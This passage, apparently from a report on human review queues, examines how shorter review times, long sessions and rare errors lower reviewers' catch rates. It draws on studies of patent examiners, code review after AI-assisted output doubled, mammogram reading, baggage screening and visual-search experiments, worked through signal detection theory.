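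Rework also makes the workload less predictable. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a team that does its tasks by hand, at about an hour each, with a team that spends half an hour checking an AI draft for each task. In their example, 15% of the drafts later come back for correction. The second team averages only 0.85 hours per task, but its times vary far more. With one new task every two hours, the formula above gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the first team and 42 for the second, although the second does less work. The second team's waits are shorter only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. At 0.9 tasks per hour, the average wait is about 3 hours with AI drafts and 5 hours without.

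These calculations assume that the reviewers who missed the error also do the rework. If customers or another department do it instead, the reviewing team's records will understate the total work that short reviews require.

### Patent examiners with less time

The best field evidence comes from the United States Patent and Trademark Office. A patent examiner searches earlier inventions to decide whether an application describes something new and not obvious. The law presumes that it does, so an examiner who runs out of time without finding a reason to reject has to grant the patent. A review queue is similar if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation.

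The U.S. patent office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) uses this rule to compare the same examiners before and after promotion. The study covers more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so examiners should not be getting stronger applications after promotion.

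The table shows the hours allowed in a simple field (compound tools) and a complex one (artificial intelligence). The last two columns give the percentage-point change in the share of applications granted across all fields, compared with the lowest grade shown.

| Pay grade | Hours, simple field | Hours, complex field | Change in grant rate | Change after separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
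| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, some authority to sign alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

As patent examiners' time per application fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. The average grant rate across all applications was 68%. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as those in the lowest grade, the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

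A higher grant rate could be an improvement if examiners with more time had been rejecting good applications. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 granted patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed about 44% of these inventions. The figure was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by examiners at the highest grade than for those granted by examiners at the lowest. The extra grants lowered the average quality, so they must have been worse than average. This does not prove that they were invalid. The comparison also covers only granted patents, so it can't show how many good applications the examiners with more time rejected.

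Besides changing the time allowed, promotion to the top two steps lets examiners sign off on some or all of their decisions alone, and they may take less care when their work gets less scrutiny. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where the formal checks stayed the same. Rejections for obviousness, which take the most time to argue, fell the most. When examiners stayed at one grade, their grant rates eventually fell, although their pay kept rising. Lack of time explains this pattern better than carelessness does, though informal supervision may also have loosened.

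A later study of drug patents, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), helps separate the two explanations. Some drug patents cover the active ingredient, usually a chemical structure that examiners can look up quickly. Others, known as secondary patents, cover features such as how the drug enters the body, which take a broader search to judge. After a promotion that cut examiners' time by 10% to 15%, the share of secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points, from an average of 86%. For active ingredients, the share fell by 2.3 points, which could be chance in a much smaller sample. If promoted examiners had simply stopped caring, the quality of both kinds of patent should have fallen.

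In 2010, the office also gave every examiner two extra hours per application. The same study reports that the quality of new secondary patents then improved. Because the extra time did not come with a change in rank, this is stronger evidence that time itself affects quality.

This evidence doesn't provide a catch rate, because nobody knows how many applications deserved rejection. Patent examiners spend hours on each application, while many other reviewers spend minutes per item, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other queues. The drug patent findings suggest that an operator who has to shorten reviews should first cut time from items whose errors are quick to find.

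### A software company that doubled its output

Code review is much closer to a fast-moving review queue. Programmers submit each proposed change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reads before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year.

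Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical pull request also got longer, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share that got a human review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers seem to be spreading the same amount of careful review over more work, although they may have approved changes without comment because the code was fine.

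Pull requests with a commented review also took longer to complete. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. Completion times for all pull requests together did recover, but He and colleagues attribute this to changes that bypassed careful human review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a related pattern in open-source AI projects. People kept reviewing about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but human comments per thousand lines of code declined. The paper interprets this decline as a sign of reduced attention. The decline is weak evidence, because AI tools may write longer code for the same task, which would lower comments per line even if reviewers read just as carefully.

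The share of pull requests at the software company that were reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. If reviewers had been missing more errors, that share might have risen. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix, once He and colleagues adjusted for developers submitting more of everything. These results are evidence against the idea that doubling the load must quickly damage quality, and against any claim that the invented curve above describes code review in general.

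The share of pull requests that the company merged into its main code also changed little, from 91% to 85%, but this is a weaker measure of quality. Careless reviewers approve bad changes along with good ones, so the merge rate can stay steady while the catch rate falls. The small drop also doesn't prove that reviewers became stricter, because authors sometimes abandon their own changes.

A revert rate is more useful because it reflects problems that someone noticed after approval. It should reveal a sudden increase in changes that visibly break the product. But it depends on how many errors the changes contained as well as on the share that reviewers caught. Suppose 10% of changes used to contain an error and reviewers caught 80% of them, so 2% of changes were approved with an error. If AI tools and automated checks reduced the share of changes with an error to 5%, human reviewers could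 catch only 60% of them and the figure would still be 2%. The company's automated reviews spread over the same months, so its steady revert rate can't show whether human reviewers became worse at finding errors.

Revert counts also leave out errors that developers repair with a later change or have not discovered yet, including security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The number of reverts can grow even when the revert rate does not. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, He and colleagues estimate, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so the company had more failed changes to undo even though the rate fell.

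## How hours on the task lower the catch rate

An operator with a larger queue can ask reviewers to work longer instead of faster. Each item then gets as much time as before, but reviewers may miss more errors as a long session goes on. Psychologists call a fall in detections during long monitoring sessions the vigilance decrement, and they have produced it in laboratories many times since the 1940s. Studies of people who check images for a living find it much less consistently.

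### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. Observers watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, detections fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

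*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, reports that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline in detection, but urging observers to pay attention had no effect. Because a telephone call helped, tired eyes can't fully explain the decline.

### Three explanations for the same decline

Mackworth's counts of detections can't show whether observers' sensitivity fell, their criterion rose, or they spent part of the watch looking or thinking elsewhere.

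Two studies from 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory blamed a rising criterion, although detections did not fall in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d' fell when observers watched a clock hand that moved smoothly and sometimes paused for a moment. In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory again found no fall in d', this time using a flash every 3.5 seconds. Observers said whether each flash was brighter than usual and whether they were sure, which gives a better estimate of d' than a plain yes or no.

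Also in 1963, Jerison and Pickett suggested that observers stop attending to the display for part of the time. Such lapses are easy to mistake for a change in sensitivity or criterion. The invented reviewer from the first section catches 84% of errors and rejects 16% of sound items. If this reviewer approves a fifth of the items without looking and reviews the rest as before, the two rates fall to 67% and 13%. The usual formulas then give a d' of 1.6 instead of 2 and a criterion of 0.35 instead of 0, although neither has changed for the items the reviewer looked at.

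Unlike these early researchers, an operator can use the queue software's timing records to spot some inattentive reviewers, because those who approve items without looking often do so in a few seconds. It is harder to spot a reviewer who daydreams with an item open.

### When sensitivity falls

John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 studies from the 1970s. By Klein and Feltmate's account, he found that the criterion consistently rose with time, and that this rise almost always explained at least part of the fall in detections and often explained all of it. In studies that found a statistically significant loss of d', the loss was about 20%.

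A loss of that size would take the invented reviewer's d' from 2 to 1.6. With the criterion still at 0, the catch rate would fall from 84% to 79%. In the first section, raising the criterion from 0 to 0.6 cut the catch rate from 84% to 66%.

Raja Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds, and observers had to compare each event with a standard held in memory. He called a task with this memory comparison a successive task. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the comparison is present at once.

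His own experiment used sounds played at 15 or 30 a minute over three 15-minute blocks. In the successive task, observers listened for a tone slightly louder than the usual one. In the simultaneous task, they listened for a tone within a burst of noise. Detections and false alarms fell in both tasks at both speeds, but sensitivity (d') fell only in the successive task at the faster speed.

Most review queues are far slower than Parasuraman's rate of 24 or more a minute. Reviewers in the invented stream would see fewer than 6 items a minute even if they checked all 10,000 in their 1,800 minutes. Queues also differ in the kind of comparison they require. A clerk who checks an invoice against the attached order has both documents in view, while a clerk who must remember what the supplier usually charges is doing a successive task.

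A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues cast doubt on Parasuraman's rule. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in most conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. The effect size is the drop from the first period to the last, divided by a measure of the random variation in the results, so 0.71 doesn't mean a 71% loss. When events came quickly and observers judged something physical, such as brightness, the loss was about the same in simultaneous tasks (0.74) as in successive ones (0.72). The average was 0.91 in the seven slow, simultaneous conditions with physical judgments, so sensitivity can fall even at a slow pace.

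### Why rare false alarms confuse the result

Many of the experiments behind these averages produced very few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that when false alarms are this rare, a change in the criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. A hypothetical reviewer with a d' of 4 shows how this happens.

Suppose this reviewer's criterion rises from 1 to 1.6 during a shift. The catch rate falls from 84% to 66%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.02%. In a sample of 200 sound items, the reviewer will probably reject none at either time. The formula for d' doesn't work with a false-alarm rate of zero, and a common remedy is to count half a false alarm. The estimated d' then falls from 3.8 to 3.2, even though the reviewer's ability to see errors hasn't changed.

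Thomson and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid this problem. Participants watched a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, a few of the other words were lures that named animals without four legs, and these drew more false alarms. When the researchers counted responses to all the words, sensitivity seemed to fall over time. When they compared only the targets with the lures, the criterion still rose but sensitivity held steady. They concluded that there was little basis for claiming that the decrement is mainly a loss of sensitivity.

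Fraulini and colleagues objected to the theory and the method. Klein and Feltmate agree that Thomson and colleagues passed over much of the older research, and they think it is unwarranted to rule out sensitivity losses across all kinds of task. But they also accept that low false-alarm rates and lapses can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, and they want researchers to repeat the earlier comparisons with methods that avoid this problem.

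One such method measures how often people detect signals of different strengths. Lower sensitivity mainly makes people miss faint signals, while lapses of attention make them miss obvious ones too. The first experiment to use this method on the vigilance decrement found lower sensitivity, a higher criterion and more lapses. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies using it found consistent support only for the higher criterion and the lapses.

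The criterion may rise because people start a session expecting more targets than there are, then adjust as they notice how few appear. In that case the cause is the rarity of targets, which the next section covers, rather than time itself.

### Items that stay on the screen

Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice each double jump. In a review queue, a wrong total on an invoice is still there when the reviewer's attention returns, and the next item doesn't appear until the reviewer has decided. Broadbent concluded in his 1971 book that detections do not decline when signals last. If he was right, the classic experiments overstate how much the catch rate falls over time in most queues.

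Reviewers can still miss lasting errors if they spend less time searching each item as the session goes on. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six experiments in which qualified staff read sets of medical images. The table shows the change from the start of a session to the end, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

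| Images read in one session | Change in catch rate | Change in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 | −3* |
| 100 chest x-rays | −8 | −5* |
| 60 bone x-rays | −1* | −27 |
| 50 mammograms | −7* | −7* |
| 27 mammograms | +15 | −8 |

The catch rate fell most in the experiment most like a laboratory vigilance task. Each CT scan consisted of 20 images that scrolled past at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down for a difficult one. In the shortest session, readers became better at finding cancer and raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because they were warming up.

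In the experiments that recorded timings, readers got 9% to 23% faster during the session. But the experiments were not designed to study time on task, and between 41% and 76% of the cases were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening. The readers also knew that no patient depended on their answers. Results from real work are therefore a better guide.

### Mammograms read in batches

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial at 46 English breast screening centres, with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. Two readers examined each woman's mammograms, in batches with a median size of 35. They worked in opposite orders for about half the batches, chosen at random, and in the same order for the rest. If readers miss more cancers towards the end of a batch, opposite orders should help,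 because a woman who comes late for one reader comes early for the other.

Having the two readers work in opposite orders made no detectable difference to cancer detection. The detection rate was 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. That interval excluded the benefit the researchers had hoped for, which was one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points. Recalls and disagreements between readers hardly changed either. In many centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that concealed the decision.

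The researchers also followed individual readers through a batch. A reader's odds of detecting a cancer were about the same for the 40th woman as for the first (a ratio of 0.99, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.05), but the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Almost all of the lost recalls must therefore have been false alarms. An operator who saw rejections fall by more than a quarter within half an hour might wrongly conclude that reviewers had begun to miss errors.

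A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes to read, which may be too short for a decline to appear. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same data, therefore joined consecutive batches unless the reader took a break of at least 20 minutes between them. It also added 2,046 cancers that screening had missed but doctors found within three years, so it could estimate a catch rate as well as a yield.

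Neither figure fell detectably over as many as 200 women in a row, which took most readers more than two hours. Recalls kept falling and readers kept speeding up, as the table shows.

| Position since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

The result is less precise than the size of the study suggests. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise, both approximate. The data are compatible with no decline, but also with a decline large enough to matter to an operator.

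Norwegian records show a small decline in cancer detections as radiologists read more mammograms without a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise a study of 148 radiologists who read mammograms from 610,104 women. Over the first 100 women whose mammograms were read after a break, detections fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or about 5%, while false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000, or 19%. That is about 50 fewer false alarms for each cancer not detected. The study did not count missed cancers. Radiologists may also have put difficult cases aside for later, so the order of the cases could explain some of the change.

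The English and Norwegian results may both come from a rising criterion that started at a different level in each country. The invented reviewer with a d' of 2 shows why the starting level matters. The criterion rises by 0.3 in each row.

| Criterion | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| From −1 to −0.7 | 98% to 96% | 50% to 38% |
| From 0.6 to 0.9 | 66% to 54% | 5% to 3% |

A reviewer who rejects items on slight suspicion can start requiring stronger evidence without missing many more errors, but one who already requires strong evidence will miss many more by doing the same. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers were closer to the first type, since their programme detects about twice as many cancers per 1,000 women as the Norwegian one, though they note that the two countries also differ in the risk of the women they screen and the time between screenings.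 English readers also spent longer on each case, which may have left them more room to speed up safely.

### Baggage screening and the pace of work

Airport screeners look for prohibited items in x-ray images of bags, and European rules limit them to 20 minutes at a time. Real weapons are too rare for airports to measure the catch rate from them, so the software adds fictional threats to some of the images. The airport knows about these seeded items in advance and can estimate the catch rate from the share that screeners find.

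*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) tested longer screening sessions at an international airport over four months. Of the 41 screeners in the analysis, 22 could work for up to an hour and 19 kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups found about 86% of the fictional threats.

In the longer sessions, the catch rate stayed level when the pace was slow or average and fell over time when the pace was fast. Screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on, whatever the pace. The researchers think the screeners were saving effort. They doubt boredom was the cause, since boredom should do the most harm when there are few bags to check.

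In an earlier study at another airport, Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Buser and colleagues report that the catch rate in that study was stable at a slower pace. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, or about one every 11 seconds, the catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The share of missed threats therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%.

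These results suggest that short reviews and long sessions do more harm together than either does alone. If an operator handles a surge by speeding up reviews and extending shifts, reviewers may miss more errors than separate tests of the two changes would predict. The figure of 5.4 a minute comes from baggage screening, so it can't serve as a limit for invoices or code, which take longer to read.

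The airport study probably understates the effect of requiring a full hour of screening, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and the average session in the longer group lasted only 35 minutes. The link with pace is also hard to interpret. The researchers measured pace as images inspected per minute, so a fast pace could mean a long line of passengers or a screener in a hurry. Screeners inspected only 15% of images at the pace that counted as high, and differences between screeners mattered far more than time and pace did.

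Field results are also mixed for radar, where the research began. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention a brief wartime report in which operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after 45, but the report gave few details of its methods. A later study mixed simulated signals into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators.

### Items completed, time since a break and time of day

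By the end of a shift, a reviewer has handled many items, may have gone a long time without a break, and is working at a later hour. The screening data make it possible to partly separate these three factors.

In the English trial, the two readers detected cancer in 0.85% of women when both were on their first batch of the day, and in the same share when both were on a later batch. This shows no sign that earlier batches wore readers out, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of case orders because readers weren't randomly assigned to read a batch first or later.

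Readers began with a higher recall rate after longer breaks. They initially recalled about 5% of women after at least eight hours away from the task, compared with about 4.7% across all breaks of 20 minutes or more, including overnight ones. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that a short break only partly returns readers to the lower criterion they have at the start of the day. An older study of seven readers at one centre, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), found that recalls were already lower in the second ten cases after a break than in the first ten. The drop came too soon for tiredness to be a likely cause.

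The best evidence here on time of day comes from baggage screening. Buser and colleagues compared two-hour periods from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m. and found no clear difference in the catch rate after allowing for pace and time on the task. The estimates for some periods were too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference, and the study did not cover night shifts.

The order of the items can also lower the rejection rate in a way that looks like fatigue. Suppose the reviewers of 500 items in the invented stream see the riskiest first, and that they catch 84% of errors and reject 16% of sound items all day. The first 200 items contain 50 errors, so reviewers reject 66 of the 200, or 33%. The other 300 contain only 20 errors, so reviewers reject about 62, or 21%, which is a drop of more than a third with no change in the reviewers' accuracy.

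The English data allow a check on this problem because some readers in the trial had to start from the other end of the batch. Recalls and reading times fell in both directions, so the mix of women can't explain the change. They also fell among sessions of similar length, so the change wasn't just due to fast readers with low recall rates choosing to work longer. An operator can run a similar check by shuffling the items within each shift, as long as none is too urgent to wait a few hours.

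## How rare errors lower the catch rate

Even reviewers who have plenty of time and regular breaks may miss a larger share of errors after the operator lowers the threshold, because the added items are mostly sound and errors become rarer in the queue. In the invented stream, 25% of the items in a queue of 200 contain an error, compared with 14% in a queue of 500, 8.5% in a queue of 1,000, 4.7% in a queue of 2,000, and 1% if people review all 10,000 items.

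Prevalence can also fall without any change to the threshold. If the software that produces the items improves and makes half as many errors of every kind, prevalence in a queue of 1,000 items falls from 8.5% to about 4.3%. The reviewers have no more work, but they see an error about once in 24 items instead of once in 12.

### Missing what seldom appears

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the best-known demonstration, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched displays that somewhat resembled baggage x-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

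A later experiment is closer to what happens when an operator lowers a threshold, because the researchers kept the same targets and added harmless items. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that volunteers searched x-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the threats when half of the bags contained one (for example, 20 threats in 40 bags), and about 40% when the same threats were in 2% of the bags (for example, 20 in 1,000). Searching 1,000 bags takes much longer than searching 40, so time on the task may explain some of the difference.

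*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) also reports false alarms, which help to show what had changed. Volunteers looked for a tool among up to 18 everyday objects. The table gives the results for the ten people who could not correct an answer. The last two columns are calculated from the group averages using the formulas in the first section.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
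|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The share of tools the volunteers missed tripled, although they seem to have been just as able to tell tools from other objects. The estimates of that ability (d') are rough because the volunteers averaged less than one false alarm each when tools were rarest.

A particular kind of error can be very rare even if errors as a whole are not. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2013) studied how often people detect very rare items, using data from a smartphone game whose players look for contraband in simulated baggage x-rays. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 prohibited items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those items 27% of the time,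 compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

Some of this gap may come from lack of practice, since players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. Whatever the cause, a queue with a good overall catch rate may still let through most errors of one rare type.

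### Stricter judgement and shorter searches

Prevalence affects both how people judge what they see and how long they keep looking. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that as targets became rarer, people's criterion for reporting one rose and they took less time to report that there was none. Neither d' nor the time they took to report a target varied with prevalence.

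Wolfe and Van Wert explain this with a model in which a searcher judges one object at a time and reports a target if an object passes a criterion. A separate quitting threshold determines when the searcher gives up. When targets are rare, the criterion becomes stricter and the searcher gives up sooner.

In a review queue, a stricter criterion and early quitting would lead to different mistakes. A reviewer with a stricter criterion notices an odd total on an invoice but lets it go, because odd totals usually turn out to be harmless. A reviewer who quits early never reaches the page with the wrong total. Timing records may reveal early quitting, since the time spent on approved items falls. They are less likely to reveal a stricter criterion, because the reviewer may read as much as before.

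People differ a lot in how soon they give up. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) asked 141 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" were much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79 between search time and accuracy. This correlation does not prove that slowing down hasty searchers would help. Fleck and Mitroff mention an experiment in which miss rates stayed fairly high even when people received "speeding tickets" for fast answers.

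Another explanation, from Fleck and Mitroff, is that people often saw the rare target but pressed the usual key out of habit. They gave ten other volunteers a key to reverse their previous answer. These volunteers missed 4% of tools at 50% prevalence and 10% at both lower levels, a difference that could be due to chance. But Peltier and Becker report that later experiments, including one of their own, did not replicate this result. Such slips are most likely in queues where reviewers approve hundreds of items by pressing the same key every few seconds.

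### What the best criterion would be

When errors are rare, a reviewer may be right to require stronger evidence before rejecting an item. Most items that look slightly suspicious are then sound, so rejecting all of them would produce many false alarms for each error stopped. Signal detection theory gives the rejection threshold that minimises the total harm from misses and false alarms.

Let x be the strength of the reviewer's impression that something is wrong, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two bell curves. If the curves have equal widths, an impression of strength x is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from an item with an error as from a sound one. Before the reviewer looks, the odds that an item contains an error are p / (1 − p), where p is the prevalence. After the reviewer looks, the odds are e^(d'x) times as high. Rejecting the item is worthwhile if these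 odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, are greater than the cost of a false alarm. Solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (false-alarm cost / miss cost)] / d'

With a sensitivity (d') of 2, a prevalence of 10%, and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the criterion c is ln(9) / 2, or 1.10. The reviewer then catches only 46% of errors and rejects 2% of sound items. If a miss is weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm, c returns to 0, and the reviewer catches 84% of errors and rejects 16% of sound items.

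The next table applies the formula to the invented stream, again with a d' of 2.

| Review volume | Prevalence | Best c, equal costs | Catch rate, equal costs | Catch rate, a miss costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 0.55 | 67% | 94% |
| 500 | 14% | 0.91 | 54% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 8.5% | 1.19 | 43% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 4.7% | 1.50 | 31% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 42% |

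The stricter criterion applies to the whole queue, including the items that were already there. If misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the reviewer would catch 34 of the 50 errors in the 200 riskiest items when reviewed alone. In a queue of 2,000 that includes those items, the same reviewer would catch only about 15 of the 50, plus about 14 of the 44 errors among the added items. This assumes that the reviewer cannot tell which items have high risk scores. A reviewer who knew each item's risk could use it in the formula instead of the queue's average.

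Reviewers respond to the consequences they feel themselves, which may differ greatly from the operator's. In the invented example from the section on thresholds, an escaped error costs the operator 500 and a false alarm costs 40. But a reviewer who rejects a sound item may have to write a justification and deal with an angry customer, while nobody may ever trace an escaped error back to the person who approved it. If the two mistakes feel equally bad to the reviewer, letting more than half of the errors through at 10% prevalence is a sensible response to the wrong incentives, and telling the reviewer to concentrate harder would not change them.

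Better incentives would not fully remove the effect either. In the last row of the table, the catch rate is only 42% even though a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm. A miss would have to count 99 times as much to bring the criterion back to 0 at 1% prevalence. The reviewer would then catch 84 of the 100 errors but also reject about 1,570 sound items a day.

Fleck and Mitroff's results roughly test whether people follow the formula. If costs stay the same and d' is 3.7, the best criterion rises by about 1.0 when prevalence falls from 50% to 2%. The volunteers' criterion rose by slightly less, about 0.8. The experimenters had warned them against habitually answering "absent", which may have limited the rise.

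In Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent's *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. Paying or praising reviewers for catching errors may therefore reduce the prevalence effect without cancelling it.

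### How large and how certain the shift is

The most complete summary of the experiments is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It combines 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%), taken from 29 publications.

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion was stricter at low prevalence than at medium prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from 1.46 to 2.14). They report this as g = −1.80 because they subtract the low-prevalence result from the medium one. This is an effect size, so it does not mean that c itself rose by 1.80. Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Professional radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices in how far their criterion moved.

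Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts. This can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, which would make the average too high. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications did not give enough data. They still expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction, but its size is much less certain and could be anywhere from 0.10 to 3.50 standard deviations.

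The size of the effect also depends on how far prevalence falls. Many of the experiments compare a prevalence of about 50% with one of 2% to 5%, a larger drop than most threshold changes would cause. With a d' of 2 and fixed costs, going from 50% to 2% raises the best criterion by 1.9. Expanding the hypothetical queue from 200 items to 2,000 raises it by about half as much.

### Why feedback makes people stricter

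In many of these experiments, people received feedback after every answer on whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger with this feedback than with none, although the interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, most of the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so people learn to expect no target next time. Summaries at the end of a block made no detectable difference, but that evidence comes from a single publication.

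Most reviewers do not find out straight away whether they were right to approve an item. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the prevalence effect in review queues.

But people can also learn that errors are rare without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, yet misses tripled, probably because a notice on the screen told people whether prevalence would be high, medium or low. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that newly trained screeners also missed more threats when threats were rare. Experienced reviewers usually have a good idea of how often errors turn up.

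Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how breast-screening specialists read the same cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a test set of images where it was common. According to the trade-press report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test set. A clinic differs from a test session in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 radiology experiment that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

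Many queues give feedback on only one kind of decision. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) gives the example of airport screeners, who may find out whether they were right when a colleague opens a bag they flagged, but probably hear nothing about a threat they missed. Reviewers are in a similar position if customers complain about wrong rejections but not about wrong approvals. This plausibly makes reviewers stricter, but the experiments mostly compared full feedback with none, so they do not test it.

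Once people have become stricter, they may stay that way. Wolfe analysed decisions by hundreds of people who used a phone app to judge whether skin lesions in sets of 80 images were cancerous. After people received feedback on a set in which 20% of the lesions were cancerous, they were stricter on the next set, even if half of its lesions were cancerous. The delay between the two sets, which ranged from minutes to days, made no significant difference.

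Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found the same persistence when novices judged whether blood cells were abnormal. Some novices received feedback while the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. When the share returned to 50% and the feedback stopped, they remained reluctant to call cells abnormal throughout the next 120 cells. If reviewers behave the same way, those used to seeing little fraud may keep approving too readily in the first days of a fraud wave.

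### When rarity makes people reject more

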